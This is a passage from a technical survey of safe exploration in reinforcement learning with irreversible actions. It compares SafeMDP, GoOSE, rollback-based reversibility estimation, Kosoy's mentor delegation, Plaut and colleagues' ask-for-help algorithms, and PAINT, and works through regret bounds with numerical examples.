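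In the 2016 experiments, a simulated rover explored a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a crater it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations. A version that didn't check whether it could return soon got stuck. Another that ignored the safety threshold entered the crater and attempted an unsafe action, as did random exploration, which also attempted an unsafe action. A version that measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but explored only a small area. The experiments used narrower confidence ranges than the theorem requires, so the proof doesn't cover these runs.

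If the safety function changes faster than $L$ allows, the inference can fail at the first step. A hidden cliff could give square B a true value of −1, yet the algorithm would still infer a lower bound of 1.5. An error in the transition map can be just as harmful, because the planned way back may not exist.

SafeMDP also explores states that have no bearing on the learner's task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, an add-on for existing algorithms that ignore safety. GoOSE allows a decision proposed by the existing algorithm only after certifying it as safe. If it can't yet do so, it takes measurements relevant to that decision, and rejects the decision if they don't establish its safety. On maps from 16 locations on Mars, GoOSE found a first safe path to a target with 30 per cent of the samples that SafeMDP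 needed. If the original algorithm has sublinear regret, so does the combination, apart from a limited number of safety measurements. This regret is measured against the best decision in the safe set, so higher rewards outside that set don't count.

### Known constraints and known safe policies

These methods learn which states are safe. A designer may instead tell the learner which states are forbidden, but this helps only if the learner also knows where its actions lead. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that knows hell is forbidden still can't tell which action leads there.

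A policy known to be safe is more useful because the learner can follow it without understanding the environment. The paper on SafeMDP describes earlier work that relied on a backup policy of this kind. But a safe policy alone doesn't make low regret possible. In the earlier example with a safe action that gives reward $c$, the learner's worst-case regret is at least $c(1-c)T$ even though it already has a safe policy.

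With resets, the learner can use a safe policy to limit the risk of exploring. Suppose a constrained MDP allows a failure probability of 5 per cent per episode, and the known policy fails 1 per cent of the time. The learner can try something else in 4 per cent of the episodes, chosen at random. Even if every trial fails, the overall failure probability is

$$0.96\times0.01+0.04\times1=0.0496 .$$

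In 1,000 episodes, the learner gets about 40 trials and can fail about 50 times without violating the constraint. In a single run, the first permanent failure would end the experiment. If the supposedly safe policy actually fails 10 per cent of the time, the learner violates the constraint even if it tries nothing new.

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm and SafeMDP don't need resets, because the learner travels back by itself. GoOSE doesn't need them in MDPs either. Turchetta and colleagues also apply GoOSE to Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for a system's best setting by trial and can test any setting after any other. For a flying robot, this means someone has to return it to the same starting condition after each flight.

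### Learned reversibility and rollback

In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the learner estimates reversibility from its own experience. For each action in each state, it keeps a running estimate of the probability of returning to that state within $K$ steps. The lower the estimate, the more the algorithm deducts from the action's reward. If an action turns out much worse than expected, a rollback returns the learner to its previous state.

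In the reported experiments, the method reduced falls by over 99.8 per cent in CliffWalking, a test problem in which the learner walks along the edge of a cliff, and raised the average total reward by 55 per cent. In Taxi, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9 per cent and raised total reward by 65.7 per cent. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that rollback was the critical part.

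Neither CliffWalking nor Taxi contains a trap. In CliffWalking, a fall is penalized by 100 and returns the learner to the start. In Taxi, an illegal pick-up or drop-off is penalized but leaves the taxi where it was. The experiments therefore show that the method avoids penalized errors, but they do not test whether it avoids irreversible ones.

Sorstkins and colleagues list the estimator, the rollback, their combination, and experiments as contributions, but no proof of safety or regret bound. The method assumes that something outside the learner can undo its last step, which is possible in a simulator but not after a helicopter has crashed. Without rollback, the learner has only the estimate of reversibility, which for an untried action is the value the designer chose at the start. If that value is too optimistic, the learner can correct it only by taking the action and failing to return.

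## Guarantees from asking a mentor

A learner without a simulator can find out what an untried action does by taking it, which may be fatal, or by asking a mentor who already knows. In Heaven or Hell, one truthful answer is enough. But a learner that asks at every step never becomes self-sufficient, so researchers try to make both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps.

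### Delegating to a mentor who avoids traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can act at each step or delegate to a mentor, who acts in its place. When it delegates, the learner sees the mentor's action and the resulting state. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setting in 2019 and knew of no earlier bound for learners that use prior knowledge or human help to avoid traps.

The learner knows the reward in each state and has a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and the probability that the mentor takes each action in each state. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an unsafe action, meaning one that lowers the optimal gain, and that in every state the mentor takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$.

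The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval of $m$ steps, the learner draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans to follow that hypothesis's optimal policy.
2. At each step, it compares the planned action with every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If the mentor would sometimes take this action in the current state under all of them, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
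3. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

If the learner discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the mentor when no action passes. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action that passes is one the real mentor sometimes takes, and these actions are safe because the mentor avoids traps.

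Suppose a machine has three settings. One earns 1 per step, one earns 0.2 and one destroys the machine. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it starts with six hypotheses. The mentor uses the best setting 10 per cent of the time and the mediocre one otherwise, so it earns 0.28 per step on average. Whichever hypothesis the learner draws, the setting it plans to use is fatal under some other hypothesis, so it delegates to the mentor. When the mentor uses the mediocre setting, the learner learns that this setting is safe and earns 0.2, but still can't tell the other two apart. It keeps delegating until the mentor uses the best setting, which takes ten delegations on average. From then on the learner earns 1 per step, more than three times the mentor's average.

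Without the threshold $\eta$, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the learner delegate whenever it planned to take a particular action. The learner therefore discards hypotheses less probable than $\eta$, at the risk of discarding the true one. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, the probability of this error is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 0.9 per cent for $N=10$ and $\eta=0.001$.

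Kosoy bounds the number of delegations using the information the learner gains from each one. Suppose the learner delegates because its planned action failed the check. Under the hypothesis it drew, the mentor takes that action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, and under some other hypothesis the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$, so watching the mentor yields information of at least order $\eta\varepsilon$. The learner's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so it delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times. In the machine example with $\eta=0.01$, the exact version of this argument gives a bound of about 4,700 delegations, though ten are enough on average.

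The normalised regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\eta^{2}}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ is the average, over the hypotheses, of Kosoy's measure of the loss from a non-fatal error. The term $\eta N$ covers the risk of discarding the truth, and $\bar t/m$ covers the poor but recoverable states in which the learner may end an interval. The square root is the reward the learner loses by following wrong hypotheses, and the last term is the reward it loses through delegation.

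If $\eta$ shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $m$ grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink at the same rate as $\eta$, while the number of delegations grows at the same rate as $m$. At $1-\gamma=10^{-8}$, a horizon of 100 million steps, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is 0.01 and $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ is 100.

The constants are large. For 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=9$, the bound on normalised regret under any one hypothesis is $136\,C(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where Kosoy leaves the constant $C$ unspecified. Even if $C$ were 1, the bound at $1-\gamma=10^{-8}$ would be 1.36, which guarantees nothing because normalised regret can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 with $C=1$ would take a horizon of about 3.5 trillion steps. With a probability of at least 80 per cent, the learner would then delegate at most about 6 million times. The regret bound also grows slightly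 faster than $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so a long list makes it much weaker.

Unlike Mentee's guarantee, Kosoy's bound measures regret from the starting state, so it also counts the reward lost by entering a trap.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, a 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues, lets the learner request a different kind of help, roll-outs, which are trial runs from its current state that show where an action leads without the learner having to take it. The regret bound depends on a number $\gamma^{*}$ (not a discount factor), which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues object that, in the worst case, both the regret bound and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to $T$.

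Both 2019 results assume a finite number of states. If the mentor always takes the same action in a given state, a learner facing 500 states can match the mentor by asking at most 500 questions, one per state, and copying the answers. This strategy fails if the learner never sees exactly the same state twice, as with camera images or medical records.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut and colleagues studied this harder case in 2024. In their model, the mentor shows which action it would take in the current state, and the learner tries to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the whole run. The learner never observes the risks it takes, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

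A vanishing error rate doesn't ensure survival, because small risks add up over a run. A learner that makes an error at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/2}$ makes about 200 errors in 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in a million. If each error is fatal with probability 0.01, the learner's chance of survival is about 14 per cent over the shorter run and about two in a billion over the longer one.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the learner's total regret to go to zero as the horizon grows, which they call subconstant regret. If the mentor is as safe as possible, the total can't fall during a run, because every additional risk increases it. But it can be lower for a longer horizon, because a learner that knows $T$ can be more careful from the first step. Kosoy's threshold $\eta$ shrinks with the horizon for the same reason.

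A learner can reduce its total risk by making fewer errors or by making each error less dangerous. It needs to do both, because it can't avoid errors altogether without asking the mentor too often.

### When to ask

To limit the danger of each error, Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that, for some number $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

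$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

The left side compares the mentor's action for the current state with the action the mentor would take in another state. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization.

The learner also knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. It uses the answers it has received to predict what the mentor would do in the current state. It acts on the prediction only if the mentor has already shown the same action in a state within distance $\epsilon$ of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

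For example, let the states be numbers between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $L=0.5$. In state 0.42, a car's control system predicts that the mentor would brake. The mentor braked in state 0.40 when asked, so the system brakes. Even if the prediction is wrong, braking adds at most $0.5\times0.02=0.01$ to the risk of catastrophe. If the nearest state where the mentor braked were 0.30, the system would ask the mentor, even if it had seen the mentor accelerate in state 0.41.

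The learner needs to know only the distance from its current state to the nearest state in which the mentor has shown the planned action. It doesn't need to know $L$.

### Three reductions

At the end of the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues ask whether a learner in an MDP with irreversible actions can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in a single run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, under similar assumptions. The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

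The starting point is a prediction problem in which the learner sees the mentor's action after every step. Suppose there are two actions and the mentor follows one of 32 policies that the learner knows. If the learner always predicts the action given by most of the policies that fit everything it has seen, each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining policies. It therefore makes at most 5 errors, however long the run.

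The first reduction removes most of this feedback. The learner asks at random in an average of $k$ out of $T$ steps and updates its predictions only from the answers. It may repeat the same error $T/k$ times on average before an answer corrects it, so it makes at most $5T/k$ errors in expectation. In general, if an algorithm with full feedback makes at most $R(k)$ errors in $k$ steps, the new one makes at most $\tfrac Tk R(k)$ in $T$ steps.

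The second reduction introduces the possibility of catastrophe and the rule for unfamiliar states. An error now adds at most $L\epsilon$ to the risk, so all the errors together add at most $L\epsilon\cdot 5T/k$. With one-dimensional states, the paper sets $k=T^{3/4}$ and $\epsilon=T^{-1/2}$. For $L=1$, this gives:

| Steps | Random questions | Most errors expected | Distance $\epsilon$ | Most risk added |
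|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 31,600 | 158 | 0.001 | 0.158 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |
| 10 billion | 31.6 million | 1,580 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |

The learner makes more errors over a longer run, but the danger of each error falls faster than the number of errors grows, so the total risk decreases. The rule for unfamiliar states adds on the order of $1/\epsilon$ questions if the states lie between 0 and 1, or 1,000 in the first row, so most questions are still random.

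The third reduction uses the same algorithm to go from avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward in a multichain MDP. It applies local generalization to the transition probabilities. If the learner copies an action that the mentor would take in a state at distance $\epsilon$, the probability of reaching any given set of next states changes by at most $L\epsilon$.

To see why this is enough, suppose the learner and the mentor start in the same state in separate copies of the MDP. An error separates them with probability at most $L\epsilon$. In the example, the total probability of separation over a million steps is at most 0.158, and after a separation the learner loses at most one unit of reward per remaining step. The expected regret is therefore at most about 158,000, or 0.158 per step. Over 100 million steps, it is at most about 5 million, or 0.05 per step. The catastrophe problem requires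 subconstant regret because the bound would be linear in $T$ if the total risk stayed at 0.158 for every horizon.

The learner never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee about catastrophe holds for all suitable payoff functions at once. The paper's own proof uses this by choosing payoffs that represent transition probabilities, which limits how far the learner's chance of being in any set of states can differ from the mentor's.

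### State-based and action-based regret

The proof also splits regret into two parts. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the learner's state and action at step $t$, and let $s^m_t$ be the state the mentor would be in if it had acted from the start. The regret is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{state-based}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action-based}} .$$

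State-based regret compares the mentor's states with the learner's, assuming the mentor's policy chooses the action in both. Action-based regret compares the mentor's actions with the learner's in the states the learner visits.

In Kosoy's two-state environment, if the mentor always takes $a$ and the learner takes $b$ at the first of 1,000 steps, action-based regret is 1 and state-based regret is 999. Action-based regret leaves out almost the entire loss, as does regret measured from the learner's own state.

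*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that state-based regret is at most $T$ times the bound on total added risk. Action-based regret is at most the number of errors, since each error loses at most one unit of immediate reward. In the million-step example, the bounds are 158,000 for state-based regret and 158 for action-based regret. If local generalization also holds for the rewards, the bound on action-based regret falls to 0.158.

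### How the number of dimensions affects the bound

With $n$-dimensional states, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to factors that depend on $L$, the policy class and the range of states visited, and a logarithm. Both are sublinear for every $n$, but only barely for large $n$. Without those factors, the power of $T$ is:

| Dimensions | $T=1$ million | Share of steps | $T=1$ billion | Share of steps |
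|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 5.6 million | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 32 million | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 390 million | 39% |

In ten dimensions, the share falls to 10 per cent only at $T=10^{22}$. The learner needs examples near almost every state it might meet, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension. Placing an example within about 0.1 of every point takes on the order of 10 examples on a line of length 1 and 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length.

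The 2024 algorithm has an added risk of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and asks the mentor roughly $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. For one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks about three times as many questions as the later algorithm (100,000 versus 32,000) and has about a third of the added risk (0.01 versus 0.03).

The exponent may be high mainly because the learner has to cover a large state space, rather than because of traps. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for MDPs that have infinitely many states but where every error is recoverable. They also assumed that similar states behave similarly. The comparison is imperfect because the learner in the later paper has a mentor's help.

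### Why both assumptions are needed

The examples so far used a small class of policies, but the theorems also allow infinite classes if they are simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies that brake below some threshold and accelerate above it have VC dimension 1. For classes with finite VC dimension, the theorems also require the states to be random enough that they don't concentrate on a small set. If an adversary chooses the exact states, the theorems require a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, which the threshold policies don't meet.

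If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, local generalization isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in this case any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions has a worst-case regret approaching 1, the highest possible value. The learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the learner knows $L$ and all the states in advance.

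Their construction divides the states between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is slightly risky near the middle. An answer in one section says nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L=1$, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain without an answer, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000 times. The average risk is only $1/40{,}000$ each time, but the learner's chance of surviving the whole run is about

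$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25},$$

or one in 77,000.

A simple policy class isn't enough without local generalization either. A single departure from the mentor's action could then be fatal, so the learner would have to make no errors. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a sublinear number of questions for some policy classes with finite VC dimension, even when the states are random.

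Suppose the mentor brakes in one very short interval and accelerates everywhere else. The learner doesn't know where the interval is, and only about five of a million random states fall inside it. If the learner asks in 10,000 steps, it will probably first reach the interval without asking, and it will accelerate because the mentor has done so in every answer. Under local generalization, this error would be nearly harmless if the mentor had accelerated in a nearby state.

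### Asking for a reset

A person can also help after the error. Xie and colleagues tested this in 2022 with PAINT, a method in which the learner decides when to ask for a reset. The person then puts the learner back in a starting state and uses the binary search described earlier to judge which of the visited states were irreversible.

PAINT trains a neural network on these judgements to predict whether a state is reversible, and requests a reset when the predicted probability falls below 0.5. It also gives every irreversible state a reward slightly below the lowest possible one. Since the learner can't leave such a state by itself, the state's value is that of receiving this reward forever. PAINT uses this value directly instead of learning it step by step.

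In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to train a robot arm to move a mug on a table and 124 to train one to insert a peg into a hole, or about one reset per 25,000 steps. It took about 750 resets to reach its final performance with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that can't get up after it flips onto its back. A comparison method needed about as many resets, but it used 3 million judgements, one at every step, while PAINT used about 8,700.

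Xie and colleagues also prove that if every prediction is within $\delta$ of the truth and rewards range from 0 to 1, the learned policy's total discounted reward is at most about $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the optimum. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 200, although no policy can earn more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require $\delta$ to be about 0.0005.

PAINT shows that a learner can need fewer resets if it recognises when it is stuck. But the learner has to enter irreversible states during training to learn what they look like, so the method is better suited to errors that a person can reset, such as a dropped mug, than to those that destroy the robot. Xie and colleagues also warn that the network may make mistakes if irreversible states appear only late in training. They leave tests on physical robots to future work.

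### The results compared

In this table, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. The entries leave out constants and logarithms.

| Work | Help | States | Regret | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | mentor acts for the learner | finite | normalised, against the optimum: $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | trial runs from the current state | finite | depends on $\gamma^{*}$, linear in $T$ at worst | linear in $T$ at worst |
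| Plaut and colleagues | mentor shows an action | infinite | risk above the mentor's: $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* | mentor shows an action | infinite | reward below the mentor's: $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Xie and colleagues | reset and judgements after an error | infinite | no bound | 80 to about 750 resets in three experiments |

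Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor because it knows the rewards and needs the mentor only for safety and occasional good choices. The two later algorithms ignore rewards and try to match the mentor, so their performance will be mediocre if the mentor's is.

### How good the mentor has to be

Kosoy's safety check depends on the mentor never taking an unsafe action. In the machine example, suppose the designer allows for the mentor using the destructive setting with probability 0.0001 at each step. Every setting then passes the check under every hypothesis, so the learner never delegates. At the first step, it uses the setting that is best under a randomly drawn hypothesis, which destroys the machine with probability $1/3$. The theorem excludes such a mentor, although one slip in 10,000 steps would be a good record for a person.

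Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make fatal errors, but their guarantee is then weaker. If the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, a learner that does the same has no regret. They say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Their bounds also give the rate at which regret falls, which can limit how soon the learner becomes unsafe when the mentor eventually fails.

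The mentor must also be available whenever the learner asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points to settings where a person already supervises the system, such as a doctor who can take over from an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car. Such a supervisor could more plausibly answer occasional questions than the 534,000 in a million steps that the ten-dimensional bound allows. The paper suggests that records of earlier demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of questions.

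### Recognising an unfamiliar state

The two later algorithms require the learner to measure the distance between states exactly. In the example with a million steps, 158 errors add at most 0.158 to the total risk because each involves a distance of at most 0.001. But if the true distance in one of these errors is 0.5 and the learner measures it as 0.001, that error alone can add 0.5. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and acknowledges that building one is a major open problem.

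Whether local generalization holds depends on how the designer represents states. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm one usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding based on size alone would place two very different cases close together. According to the paper, a better encoding would place them far apart, and the learner doesn't need the encoding itself, only a way to tell how far a state is from those it has asked about. That requirement is easier to meet, but the distances must still reflect the true risks.

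No measure of distance helps if the learner can't observe the relevant facts. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, but the record given to the system doesn't mention the allergy. If the system has already asked about another patient with an identical record, and the doctor prescribed the drug, then the distance between the two records is zero and the system can prescribe the drug to the allergic patient without asking. The paper lists full observability and a known policy class among its limiting assumptions.

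Kosoy's learner doesn't need a measure of similarity, but the true environment must be on its list of hypotheses. If it isn't, a fatal action may be safe under every hypothesis on the list, and the learner then takes that action without delegating. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods partly for this reason and partly because updating beliefs is often too slow in complex environments.

The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also requires a great deal of computation, and the paper states that it isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm replaces an infinite policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it. For a class with VC dimension 5, the general upper bound on the size of a set accurate enough for a million steps is about $10^{38}$ policies.

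The paper also proposes studying learners that have no mentor but can learn from bad, non-fatal experiences. For example, a person who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. The current model can't represent this kind of learning because the learner gets feedback only from the mentor.
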